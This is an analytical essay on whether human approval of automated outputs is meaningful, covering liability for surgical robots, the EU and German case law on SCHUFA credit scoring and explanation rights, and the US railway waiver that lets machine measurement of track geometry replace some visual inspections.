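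Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, the maker of a medical device usually has a duty to warn the doctor rather than the patient. For example, if a maker knows that its navigation software is unreliable in patients who have had sinus surgery, it must warn the surgeon, who is expected to weigh the risk for each patient and discuss it with her. If the warning was adequate, the patient generally cannot sue the maker for failing to warn her directly, but she may still have a claim that the product was defective.

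In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that broad readings of this doctrine could prevent patients and courts from finding out whether a technology's developers and vendors acted reasonably. If a warning to the surgeon ends the case, the maker may never have to explain why it sold a product with that weakness.

The doctrine makes sense only if the doctor can use the warning. A surgeon who reads that a display is "unreliable after earlier sinus surgery" knows which patients to treat differently. If the warning is only that "the displayed position may occasionally be wrong", the surgeon can't tell when to worry, and taking it literally would mean not using the display at all. A vague warning leaves the surgeon with a risk they don't know how to control, so a court should give it less weight in the maker's defence.

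### Trusting a colleague and trusting a robot

Surgeons don't have to check everything their human colleagues do. Swiss criminal law applies a principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), which courts first developed for road traffic. A driver may assume that others will obey the rules, and a surgeon may assume that the anaesthetist is taking proper care. Each is mainly responsible for their own work. The assumption no longer holds if there are concrete signs that the trust is misplaced, for example if the anaesthetist seems confused. Surgeons also have to select, instruct and monitor the staff to whom they delegate, but they don't have to watch them constantly.

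De Snaijer concludes that this principle does not currently cover robots, though no Swiss statute or case expressly says so. The courts have applied it only to people, and a robot cannot be criminally responsible. If surgeons could disclaim responsibility for the robot's share of the work, there would therefore be a responsibility gap. As the law stands, the surgeon must supervise the robot's work more closely than a competent colleague's, even if the robot is more accurate.

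De Snaijer thinks this asks too much of surgeons. She would still have them review the whole operating plan, but not double-check every small movement, because checking each one would defeat the purpose of using a precise machine. She proposes that once a competent authority has certified a robot as safe, a surgeon could rely on it much as on a colleague. Until then, a principle of mistrust would apply, and a surgeon using a robot still on trial would have stricter duties.

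One objection is that certification may not justify that much trust. Reuters cites a research letter that linked 60 AI devices authorised by the FDA to 182 recalls, 43% of them less than a year after authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most AI devices in the United States do not have to be tested on patients, because makers can cite similar products already on the market, including products without AI. The American figures do not refute De Snaijer's proposal, because Switzerland uses a different procedure, in which an independent body certifies a surgical robot. But they are a reason to ask what a certificate is based on before trusting a device because it has one.

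Certification also applies to a type of robot, whereas registration has to succeed on each patient. A certificate could reasonably relieve the surgeon of checking whether the robot can follow a path to within half a millimetre, but it can't show whether someone has knocked the tracker that morning. The proposal works best if surgeons can rely on what the certifying body tested but must still check what can change between operations.

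It would also leave open who is responsible when a trusted robot fails. De Snaijer says that the manufacturer, or whoever was in charge of maintenance, could be criminally responsible for a malfunction. If neither was careless, it may be right that nobody is punished, but the patient may still need money for further treatment.

### Whether makers should bear more

Hashimoto and colleagues leave the final decision with the surgeon but say the developer must design and test the system properly, and the hospital must vet it, install updates, monitor its performance and withdraw it if it does badly. In their example, failures by the developer, the hospital and the surgeon combine to injure a patient's bile duct. This places more responsibility on institutions than the phrase "final decision-maker" suggests, though a court is still likely to examine the surgeon's judgement first.

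Pasquale would shift more of the burden to makers when a machine replaces a physician. In his Brookings essay he favours strict liability for such automation, which means the maker can owe compensation without having been careless. He would keep a less stringent standard for automation that assists a physician. Citeline's *More Robots In The Operating Room Could Mean More Lawsuits* summarises two of his reasons, which are that strict liability encourages makers to keep improving their products and that it may deter them from automating too early in fields that still depend on human expertise. Cho (2026), in *Liability Standards In Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, considers the same choice of standard for robots that operate autonomously.

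Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose dividing responsibility in advance through "Robo-Terms". They take the idea from Incoterms, the standard terms that divide duties between buyers and sellers at each stage of a shipment. For the knee operation, the terms might hold the maker responsible for warning of a poor scan, the surgeon for approving the plan and checking the registration, and the hospital for maintaining the trackers. But a maker with more bargaining power than the hospital could use the terms to assign every check to the surgeon, including checks that the software makes impossible.

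Pasquale's distinction between robots that assist a surgeon and robots that replace one is hard to apply when approval is nominal. Formally, a robot whose plan a surgeon must approve assists the surgeon. But if the surgeon cannot see how the software chose its landmarks and has no other way to check them, the robot has in effect replaced the surgeon's judgement on that point, and the argument for strict liability applies. The same is true if the software displays everything clearly but the hospital allows only two minutes to review each plan. In that case the cause is a timetable that the maker did not set, and holding the maker strictly liable would compensate the patient without giving the hospital any reason to change the timetable.

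## Approving a decision about a person: credit

In lending, the difficulty usually comes before a person approves the decision, whereas in surgery much can go wrong afterwards. A score and a cut-off may have settled the result before a loan officer opens the file. European courts have therefore had to decide whether the officer's signature or the calculation of the score counts as the decision about the applicant.

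### From the application to the refusal

| Step | What happens | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The applicant states income and debts, and the lender obtains a record of past payments from a credit agency | The applicant, by correcting an error |
| Score | A model turns the data into a number | Whoever designs the model |
| Cut-off | The lender's policy sorts applications by score | The managers who set the policy |
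| Referral | Software sends some files to a loan officer | The managers who choose the range for referral |
| Decision | The officer decides, or signs a drafted refusal | The officer, if declining to sign has an effect |
| Notice | The lender informs the applicant | The applicant, by contesting the refusal |

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. It automatically grants the 600 applications with scores of 600 or more. Officers decide the 150 with scores from 540 to 599, and refuse 60 of them. The software drafts refusals for the 250 with scores below 540, and officers sign all but five.

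All 305 refusals carry an officer's name. Officers grant 60% of applications in the middle range, so their judgement clearly matters there. They refuse 98% of applications scoring below 540, and these 245 refusals make up four fifths of the total. Applicants cannot tell from the letter which range their refusal came from.

Below the cut-off, an officer's power again depends on what happens if they decline to sign. If the file only goes to a manager who applies the same cut-off, the cut-off determines the result.

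### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders, landlords and other businesses with information on people's creditworthiness. The lawyer Michael Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the company holds data on more than 68 million people. It bases its scores on the assumption that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics.

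The leading case on credit scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

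OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the CJEU. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023.

The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation controlling the data, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

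The CJEU split the rule into three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the judges found this broad enough to cover calculating a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. The score met this condition because SCHUFA's system produced it automatically. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. For this, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

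In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

Their other argument was that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", but SCHUFA would then not owe OQ that information. The bank might owe it but would generally not have it, so each organisation could truthfully refer her to the other.

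The ruling made scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The most likely exception rested on a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was sufficient, because it regulated how scores are used and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### What the employee's signature is worth

The judgment does not depend on whether a bank employee signed OQ's refusal. If a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, the decision has already been made when the file reaches the employee, and a signature does not make it less automated. SCHUFA therefore cannot avoid its duties by pointing out that its customers employ people to approve refusals.

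The argument about the gap also applies to the bank's employee, because a bank that does not know how SCHUFA arrived at a score cannot explain it to its staff. The employee may see that the score is low but not whether an old telephone bill or a mistaken entry lowered it, so on that point even a conscientious employee's approval is nominal.

The CJEU did not decide whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision. Huertas advises lenders that rely substantially on a score to assume that Article 22 binds them too. He says they must be able to show a "genuine, individualised review" when a customer challenges a refusal based mainly on a score. If he is right, a nominal approval leaves both organisations open to challenge under Article 22, while a substantive approval protects the bank because its refusal is no longer based solely on automated processing.

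The ruling also gives the score-maker duties that are awkward for a company like SCHUFA. It has no contract with the people it scores, so it cannot easily claim that the score is necessary for one. It must offer them human intervention, but its staff can only recheck the score. The loan is granted or refused by the bank, whose staff usually cannot explain the score. A useful review of a disputed refusal needs people from both, which is a good reason for a lender's contract with an agency to require prompt answers to queries about individual scores.

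### How much reliance is too much

There is no threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Nathan Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not when another treats it as one factor among several. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each of its customers, which may include employers, insurers and landlords as well as banks, will use the score.

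A small calculation supports SCHUFA's argument that its customers decide. Suppose a lender gains *G* if a borrower repays and loses *L* if the borrower does not. With a probability of repayment *p*, lending pays on average only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The lender chooses the cut-off, which determines what a score means for the applicant. A lender that gains €500 from a good loan and loses €5,000 on a bad one needs a repayment probability of at least 90.9%. A lender that gains €1,000 and risks the same loss needs at least 83.3%. OQ's score was 85.96%. If that score is read literally as a probability of repayment, the first lender would refuse her and the second would accept her.

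This does not defeat the ruling. OQ could ask the bank what its cut-off was, but only SCHUFA could explain why her score fell below it. The calculation is better evidence that the bank and SCHUFA both took part in the decision than that SCHUFA had no part in it.

Reliance is harder to prove. Agreement with the score is as ambiguous as a low override rate. In the invented example above, officers who refuse 98% of applicants below the cut-off may be following the score or judging the files for themselves. To find out, the lender could give 100 of these files to other officers without the score. If they refuse 95, the score probably made little difference. If they refuse 55, it seems to have settled about 43 cases. The Wiesbaden court had a finding about how often refusals follow low scores, which is weaker evidence than such an experiment but far easier to obtain.

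Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. This would be a sensible rule for explanations, since people have reason to check a score before anyone relies on it, but it would read Article 22 too broadly, because it would also make scoring unlawful in principle where a lender gives the score little weight.

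### German courts and the missing proof

Applicants in Germany then had to show that a bank had drawn strongly on their score, although the bank held the evidence. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* finds that courts of first instance tended to be generous to applicants on this point. On 26 March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred the score's determining role from its commercial use and from letters from banks. The court accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a decision.

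Several higher regional courts (*Oberlandesgerichte*, or OLG) were stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), an order indicating how the court expects to rule, finds no Article 22 decision if the score is one of several criteria and its recipient keeps real discretion to depart from it. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) requires claimants to show that a business's decision in their own case rested wholly or mainly on the score.

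Approval that is only nominal could satisfy the Nuremberg approach. A bank may allow its officers to depart from the score, but they may never do so because each departure takes half an hour of extra work. These officers have "real discretion" if the term means permission to disagree, but not if it means that they consider the file and sometimes decide otherwise. The second reading fits the CJEU's ruling better, since the finding that low scores almost always led to refusal concerned what banks did, regardless of what their staff were allowed to do.

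According to the editorial headnote to OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a claim to stop automated scoring succeeds only if the decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. A bank also stood between SCHUFA and OQ, so the two rulings are compatible only if a bank that merely follows the score is not "intervening on its own responsibility".

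Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), stays closer to the CJEU's wording. It treats profiling as itself a decision if the profiling decisively guides the third party's action and so significantly affects the person.

Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores, and the higher regional court in Dresden later ordered SCHUFA to reveal more, including the weights of its criteria. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, or BGH) set those rulings aside on 21 October 2026 because the Dresden court had not established whether the claimants had suffered a disadvantage connected with their scores, which it must now examine.

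The BGH also made the disadvantage much easier to prove. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), claimants need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an unfavourable decision, such as the refusal of a loan, followed at around that time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA welcomed the judgment as confirming its practice on central points. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* describes that reading as too narrow, because the BGH accepted that such claims can exist and gave consumers a practical way to prove them.

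The presumption gives SCHUFA a new reason to care whether its customers' approvals are substantive. The other side can normally rebut a factual presumption with contrary evidence. The best evidence would be a note in the bank's file that, for example, an officer refused the loan because the applicant had just lost his job. SCHUFA does not hold that file, so it depends on its customers to review applications properly and to be able to show that they did.

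### What the applicant may learn

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned how much a credit agency must explain if its score counts as a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances inadequate in an automated assessment.

The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. CK still received nothing more, because the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered that the agency had done its duty. The information she did have indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

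An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list scores it had calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether its account was true.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. The court did not adopt the expert's list. An agency must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty. The agency also had to explain why the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the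 result it gave CK.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender might tell the fisherman whose winter income made his score misleadingly low: "Your score was 512. With your average income over twelve months it would have been 556, and our cut-off is 540." He would then know what to dispute. A loan officer would benefit from the same explanation before signing the refusal.

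An explanation of this kind identifies a change that would alter the score, but does not show whether the model is right to give the changed factor so much weight. An agency that chooses which change to mention can also pick a harmless one and leave out another that would reveal discrimination.

Agencies cannot refuse to explain merely by invoking trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally prevail was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Review by an independent authority or court protects the agency's business and still allows its explanation to be checked against the real calculation, which CK could not do.

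OQ obtained a ruling on her score on 19 November 2025, seven years after her complaint. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had breached her right of access by not explaining the specific factors and weights behind her score of 85.96%. According to Berliner Zeitung, the letters SCHUFA sent in 2023 to the four claimants in the BGH case listed scores, rating levels and probabilities in tables and referred readers to the internet for more. The BGH similarly found that these letters would not be enough if the claimants establish their right to an explanation.

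### A simpler score and a new law

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. Huertas reports that it uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data, and awards up to 999 points rather than giving a percentage. People can see their score free of charge and recalculate it themselves. SCHUFA describes the change as voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators think the CJEU's rulings had made greater transparency unavoidable.

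SCHUFA gives a person with no recorded payment problem 264 points for this criterion. Someone who has just settled one receives 100 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two, which is still 112 fewer than someone with a clean record. If the problem remains unresolved, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

The 12 criteria cover payment problems, the number and age of accounts and credit cards, recent credit enquiries, telephone and mail-order accounts, the age of the SCHUFA record and the person's age. Income is not included, so a loan officer who looks at a payslip has relevant information that the score lacks. One could therefore check whether a lender draws strongly on the score by finding out how often it approves low-scoring applicants because they have a good income.

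The new score replaces six that SCHUFA had produced for different industries. Applicants and lenders now see the same number, which makes a refusal easier to discuss. But a mistaken entry will affect a person's score with every business that uses the new system, whereas its effect could previously vary between industry scores. By March 2026 about a quarter of the companies using the industry scores had switched, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, an applicant will have to find out which score the lender used before an explanation can help.

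Transparency does not reduce a bank's dependence on the score, and officers may be more tempted to follow a score they can explain in two sentences. SCHUFA's reform gives approvers better evidence but does not change how much time they have or how free they are to disagree.

The German parliament has also changed the law. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that the government planned a new section of the Federal Data Protection Act, § 37a, in response to the CJEU's finding that scoring could itself be a prohibited decision. Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) records the vote on 17 April 2026. *Drucksache 209/26* (2026), from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, shows § 37a replacing § 31, which the Wiesbaden court had doubted.

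According to Reuters, the new rules take effect on 20 November 2026 and require SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not anyone has been refused a loan or a tenancy because of the score. This removes much of the practical difficulty that Genicot identified, because an agency no longer has to predict whether a customer will draw strongly on a score to know whether it must explain that score. The GDPR's test still matters for whether a particular automated decision is lawful and for the applicant's right to human intervention.

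The industry association Bitkom (2026) argued that a February draft failed to provide legal certainty. It objected most to an absolute ban on using addresses and account data, which it said would endanger established methods of preventing fraud. The objection has some force, since a nonexistent address is a useful warning sign. But when a scoring model lowers an applicant's score for living in a poor district, the reduction reflects what the neighbours did, and a loan officer cannot correct for that without knowing that the address affected the score.

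### When a person counts as involved

The SCHUFA case concerned a company that produces credit scores. When a lender calculates its own scores, whether a decision is "solely" automated depends more on what the officer does, but the GDPR does not define how much a person must contribute. Two newer sets of rules are more explicit about this.

| Rule | Operative words | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | 25 May 2018 |
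| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | 5 February 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions | The person must "know how to interpret and use" the output, "review and analyze" it, and have "authority to make or change the decision" | 1 January 2026; businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements |

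The British Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. In other respects the Act is more permissive than EU law. Lenders may generally leave significant decisions to a machine if they tell applicants about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

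California's wording is the easiest to apply to the three loan officers described earlier. Hale, who never opened her files, did not "review and analyze" anything. Dunn, whose "disagree" button did nothing, had no authority to change the decision. Roy's lender would have human involvement in the 120 files she checked each day but not in the 80 she signed unread, although the signatures on both look identical.

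These requirements cover competence, actual use, a real alternative and some access to evidence, but they do not mention time or freedom from penalty. A lender could therefore argue that an officer who loses her bonus for disagreeing still has authority to change decisions. The regulations will also matter less for lending than they appear to, because California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal statute on financial privacy.

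The British and Californian tests are based on the person's contribution, while the CJEU looked at the effect of the score, so the results can differ. Suppose officers read every file carefully, understand the score and may depart from it, but still follow it in 98% of cases because they think it is the best single predictor of repayment. That is human involvement under California's definition, and probably under the British one, but in the EU the lender might still be "drawing strongly" on the score. The CJEU's approach is better at applying the rules to the company that produces the score, while the other two give a lender clearer guidance on how to organise its officers' work.

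### Giving reasons, whoever decided

In the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses a consumer's application, it must state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

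Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit to be "specific" and to include the principal ones. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score, so "You scored 512 and we require 540" is not sufficient. "Your income is too low for the amount requested" may be sufficient if income was one of the factors that actually lowered the score.

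Regulation B contains no exception for models whose results are hard to explain. A lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for a refusal cannot send a lawful notice, whether or not an officer signed the refusal. In November 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to the regulation concerning discrimination, including whether a lender can be liable for practices that appear neutral but harm one group more than another, but it did not propose changing the duty to give reasons.

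The SCHUFA case helps to show a weakness in the American approach, which gives applicants the reasons for a refusal but no general right to have a person reconsider it. An applicant told that "insufficient length of employment" was decisive may know that the lender has the wrong starting date and still have to persuade someone to check it.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that combines a score with human judgement must take its reasons for a refusal from the stage that the applicant failed. If the fisherman scores 512 and the lender refuses him for that, the notice must name factors from the score, even if an officer signed it and added a plausible reason of her own. If he passes the cut-off with 560 but an officer refuses him because of an irregularity in his bank statements, the notice must give her reason. To write the notice correctly, the lender has to know whether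 he failed at the cut-off or at the officer's review.

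## Approving a finding, or the absence of one: infrastructure inspection

A refused loan leaves a file that someone could have read and a letter that the applicant can dispute, while many decisions in railway inspection leave neither. An inspector confirms or rejects any defect that the sensors on a measuring train report, but if they report nothing, trains keep running at full speed without anyone being asked to approve it.

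### Defects without an approver

Suppose a line has 50 dangerous defects. The sensors find 40 of them and also raise ten false alarms. A perfect inspector confirms the 40 defects and rejects the false alarms, which gives her an override rate of 20%. All her decisions are right, but the ten defects the sensors missed remain in the track. More time, better training or greater freedom to disagree would not help her find them, because she only reviews what the sensors report. Someone would have to search for them separately, by walking the line or using another kind of sensor.

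Planting false findings among the real ones would not expose this problem either, because that tests only the inspector. To expose it, the railway would have to run the sensors over track with known defects and count how many they report.

Two Canadian derailments show that defects can go unreported for different reasons. NetNewsLedger's *Rail fracture behind B.C. gas train derailment exposes inspection gap* (2026) describes a freight train derailment near Fort Steele, British Columbia, in November 2025. Twelve cars left the track, and one punctured tank car released at least 38,000 litres of liquefied petroleum gas. Investigators found a fatigue crack in a part of the rail that the railway did not routinely inspect. Trains' *Broken rail led to CN derailment in New Brunswick* (2024) reports an earlier case in which the railway had inspected the rail several times without detecting the flaw.

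Sometimes there is no breach of the rules to detect. Thirteen loaded grain cars derailed near Devlin, Ontario, in June 2025. According to The Safety Mag's *CN grain train derailment highlights risks of unmanaged rail stress*, the investigation highlighted how rail stress, maintenance practices and heavy traffic in one direction can together cause a derailment even on track that meets inspection standards.

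Fort Steele raises questions for whoever decided which parts of the rail to inspect, New Brunswick for whoever chose or carried out the inspections, and Devlin for the people who write the standards. None is about a person who approved a machine's finding, and the investigators do not answer them by assigning blame. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R25W0047*, on the Devlin derailment, states that assigning fault or liability is not the board's function.

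### From the sensor to the repair

A track geometry measurement system records the shape of the track as a train passes over it, including the distance between the rails and any dips or humps. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sorts track into classes, and faster track has tighter limits. The height limits below come from the FRA's *Repealing a Track Surface Requirement* (2026) and apply to the middle of a 62-foot line stretched along the rail.

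| Track class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed for freight trains, miles per hour | 10 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Largest permitted dip or hump, inches | 3 | 2¾ | 2¼ | 2 | 1¼ |

Suppose a measuring car finds a dip of 2⅛ inches on class 4 track.

1. The software compares the dip with the two-inch limit and lists it as an "exception".
2. An analyst studies the trace. Some exceptions are false. For example, the measured distance between the rails can jump at a frog, the part of a switch where two rails cross.
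3. The analyst validates the finding, and the railway lowers the speed limit to 40 miles per hour.
4. An inspector goes to the spot and measures the dip by hand.
5. A crew packs stone under the track to raise it, and the railway restores the old speed limit.

The lower speed limit makes the track lawful before anyone has repaired it, because a dip of 2⅛ inches is within the limit for class 3. A dip of 2½ inches would exceed the class 3 limit too, so the railway would have to lower the speed by two classes, to 25 miles per hour.

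A dip of 1⅞ inches on the same line would produce no exception. If it deepens by an eighth of an inch a week, it will pass the two-inch limit during the second week. When the measuring car returns after four weeks, the dip will be 2⅜ inches deep, which requires a drop of two classes. The software will then report a serious finding where it had reported none, and trains will have run over an unlawful dip at full speed for nearly three weeks.

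The FRA expects a railway's inspectors to act before a defect reaches the limit if they are concerned that it may get worse before the next inspection. An inspector who knows that the ground is wet at that spot can judge that risk. But the inspector has to see the dip or receive the measurement, and a system that passes on only exceptions will not supply a measurement that is still within the limit.

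### What the American waiver allows

Federal rules normally require a person to inspect busy main lines by eye twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to reduce this to twice a month for railways that also measured track geometry by machine every month. The FRA granted part of the request for five years, subject to twelve conditions, in a decision letter of 5 December (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025).

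| Condition | What the railway must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give 30 days' notice, with a list of the lines and the previous month's inspection records |
| 2 | Train inspectors, supervisors and other affected staff before it starts |
| 3 | Keep the same lines in the scheme for a year at a time |
| 4 | Supply technical data, maintenance records and training records on request |
| 5 | Use equipment that can measure what the geometry rules limit |
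| 6 | Measure main track and sidings at least monthly; crossovers and diverging routes are exempt |
| 7 | Keep at least one visual inspection a week where the rules would otherwise require two |
| 8 | Have a qualified person review the data, check every defect in the field, and protect the track in time |
| 9 | Keep defects within set limits or return to the normal number of visual inspections |
| 10 | Report each month on inspections, defects, missed inspections and derailments |
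| 11 | Report each year on accidents and on how the track has changed |
| 12 | Notify the FRA of any derailment on these lines within 24 hours |

Two further conditions apply only to railways that choose to collect evidence of other benefits, such as fewer injuries to inspectors.

Condition 8 gives the reviewer an unusual role, because every exception the machine reports counts as a defect unless a qualified person rejects it as erroneous. A reviewer who accepts everything without looking will cause some unnecessary speed restrictions but will not put a train in danger. The dangerous mistake is to reject a real defect, and the rule requires the reviewer to make an active decision to do that.

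The time limits are less protective. The AAR had asked for 48 hours to deal with the most serious defects, which require a drop of two or more speed classes, and 72 hours for the rest. The FRA instead requires railways to protect the track from the most serious defects "upon notification" and from the rest within 24 hours of notification. But the letter defines notification as the moment the qualified person reviews and validates the data.

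If a car measures a defect at 9 a.m. on Monday and the reviewer validates it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the railway has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. That is 72 hours after the measurement, the period the AAR wanted. For a serious defect, the railway must act on Wednesday, but trains may have been crossing the defect for two days by then. The letter requires review "promptly and without unreasonable delay" but sets no limit in hours.

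A shortage of reviewers therefore postpones the deadline as well as the review. Whoever decided how many reviewers to employ would usually be to blame for the delay, since each reviewer may be working as fast as careful checking allows. The required monthly report includes the date of each machine inspection but not the time someone validated its findings, which the FRA would have to request separately.

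### A limit on the defects that machines can count

Condition 9 allows no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested and no more than 0.1 serious ones. A railway that tests 600 miles may have 12 defects, but none of them can be serious, since 0.1 per 100 miles comes to 0.6. It would have to test 1,000 miles to be allowed one serious defect. A railway that exceeds either limit must return to two visual inspections a week until it is back within both limits.

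This gives the railway a reason to reject findings, because findings that its reviewer calls erroneous do not count. naviHealth's case managers faced the opposite pressure, since their employer wanted them to agree with the machine. The Federal Railroad Administration anticipates a related trick, in which a railway imposes a speed restriction just before a measuring run and lifts it afterwards without repairing anything. The agency can run its own measuring vehicles over the same lines and compare the results. It can also pause the waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railway's, even if the railway has met every condition.

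The more basic weakness is that the limits cover only geometry. A line with perfect geometry and 20 missing bolts would pass, and the railway could continue with fewer visual inspections, even though a person, rather than the machine, would be likely to notice the missing bolts. The FRA does require railways to list derailments, analyse any that the track caused, and state whether a machine or a person found each defect, and it plans to evaluate the results after the first year. It could learn from those records which defects people still find and machines miss, but not what the cancelled inspections would have found.

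The cost of cancelling inspections is easy to estimate for a defect that only a person can see. Let *T* be the number of days between visual inspections and *v* the chance that an inspector notices the defect on any one of them. If the defect appears at a random time, the first inspection comes *T*/2 days later on average. Each miss adds *T* days, and an inspector misses the defect 1/*v* − 1 times on average before finding it. The average delay is therefore

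*T*/2 + *T* × (1/*v* − 1) = *T* × (1/*v* − ½)

If inspectors notice the defect half the time, they find it after an average of 5.25 days with two inspections a week and 10.5 days with one. With the two inspections a month that the AAR proposed, finding it would have taken about 23 days. Halving the number of inspections doubles the delay whatever the value of *v*, unless fewer inspections allow inspectors to do each one more carefully.

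The FRA had little evidence on this question. Railways began testing the technology in 2018, but several never reduced visual inspections below the required number. An advisory group that included both sides met 11 times to review the results but could not agree. The agency concluded that the tests had shown potential safety benefits from more frequent machine measurement. That finding does not establish that railways can safely do without half of their visual inspections.

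The public announcement did not make the difference clear. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), the head of the FRA described the technology as a way to "enhance already effective visual inspections". That description fits a railway that adds the machine and keeps both weekly inspections, but the waiver also lets a railway drop one of them.

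### Ninety per cent and 26 per cent

CSX, a large freight railway in the eastern United States, planned to begin using the waiver on 1 July 2026. The lawyer Matthew Leffler writes in FreightWaves that the plan covers more than 3,000 route miles, including busy lines along the I-95 corridor. Most of the equipment is boxcars that take measurements without a crew on board.

Leffler quotes an AAR spokesman who said that automated inspection is more effective than visual inspection alone, "in some cases reducing track geometry defects by 90 percent". The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, counters that the technology can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a human being, figures quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026).

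Both claims could be true, because they measure different things. If 100 defects include 26 that machines can detect, and machine inspection eliminates 90% of those, 2.6 of them remain along with the other 74, so the total falls by about 23%. This calculation assumes that the union's percentages refer to the number of defects found on real track. If they refer to the kinds of defect listed in the rules, they are a poor guide to how many defects machines can detect, since one common kind could outnumber ten rare ones. The AAR's figure describes the best cases, and neither figure is a count of derailments.

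Unions and inspectors say the machines miss defects such as broken rails and overgrown vegetation, and inspectors stressed the value of an experienced eye at switches in their comments to the FRA. Condition 6 partly supports their point about switches, because it does not require machines to measure crossovers or diverging routes. The point about broken rails needs qualifying, because the waiver changes only the frequency of visual inspections, and railways also use other equipment, such as ultrasonic testers, to look for flaws inside the rail.

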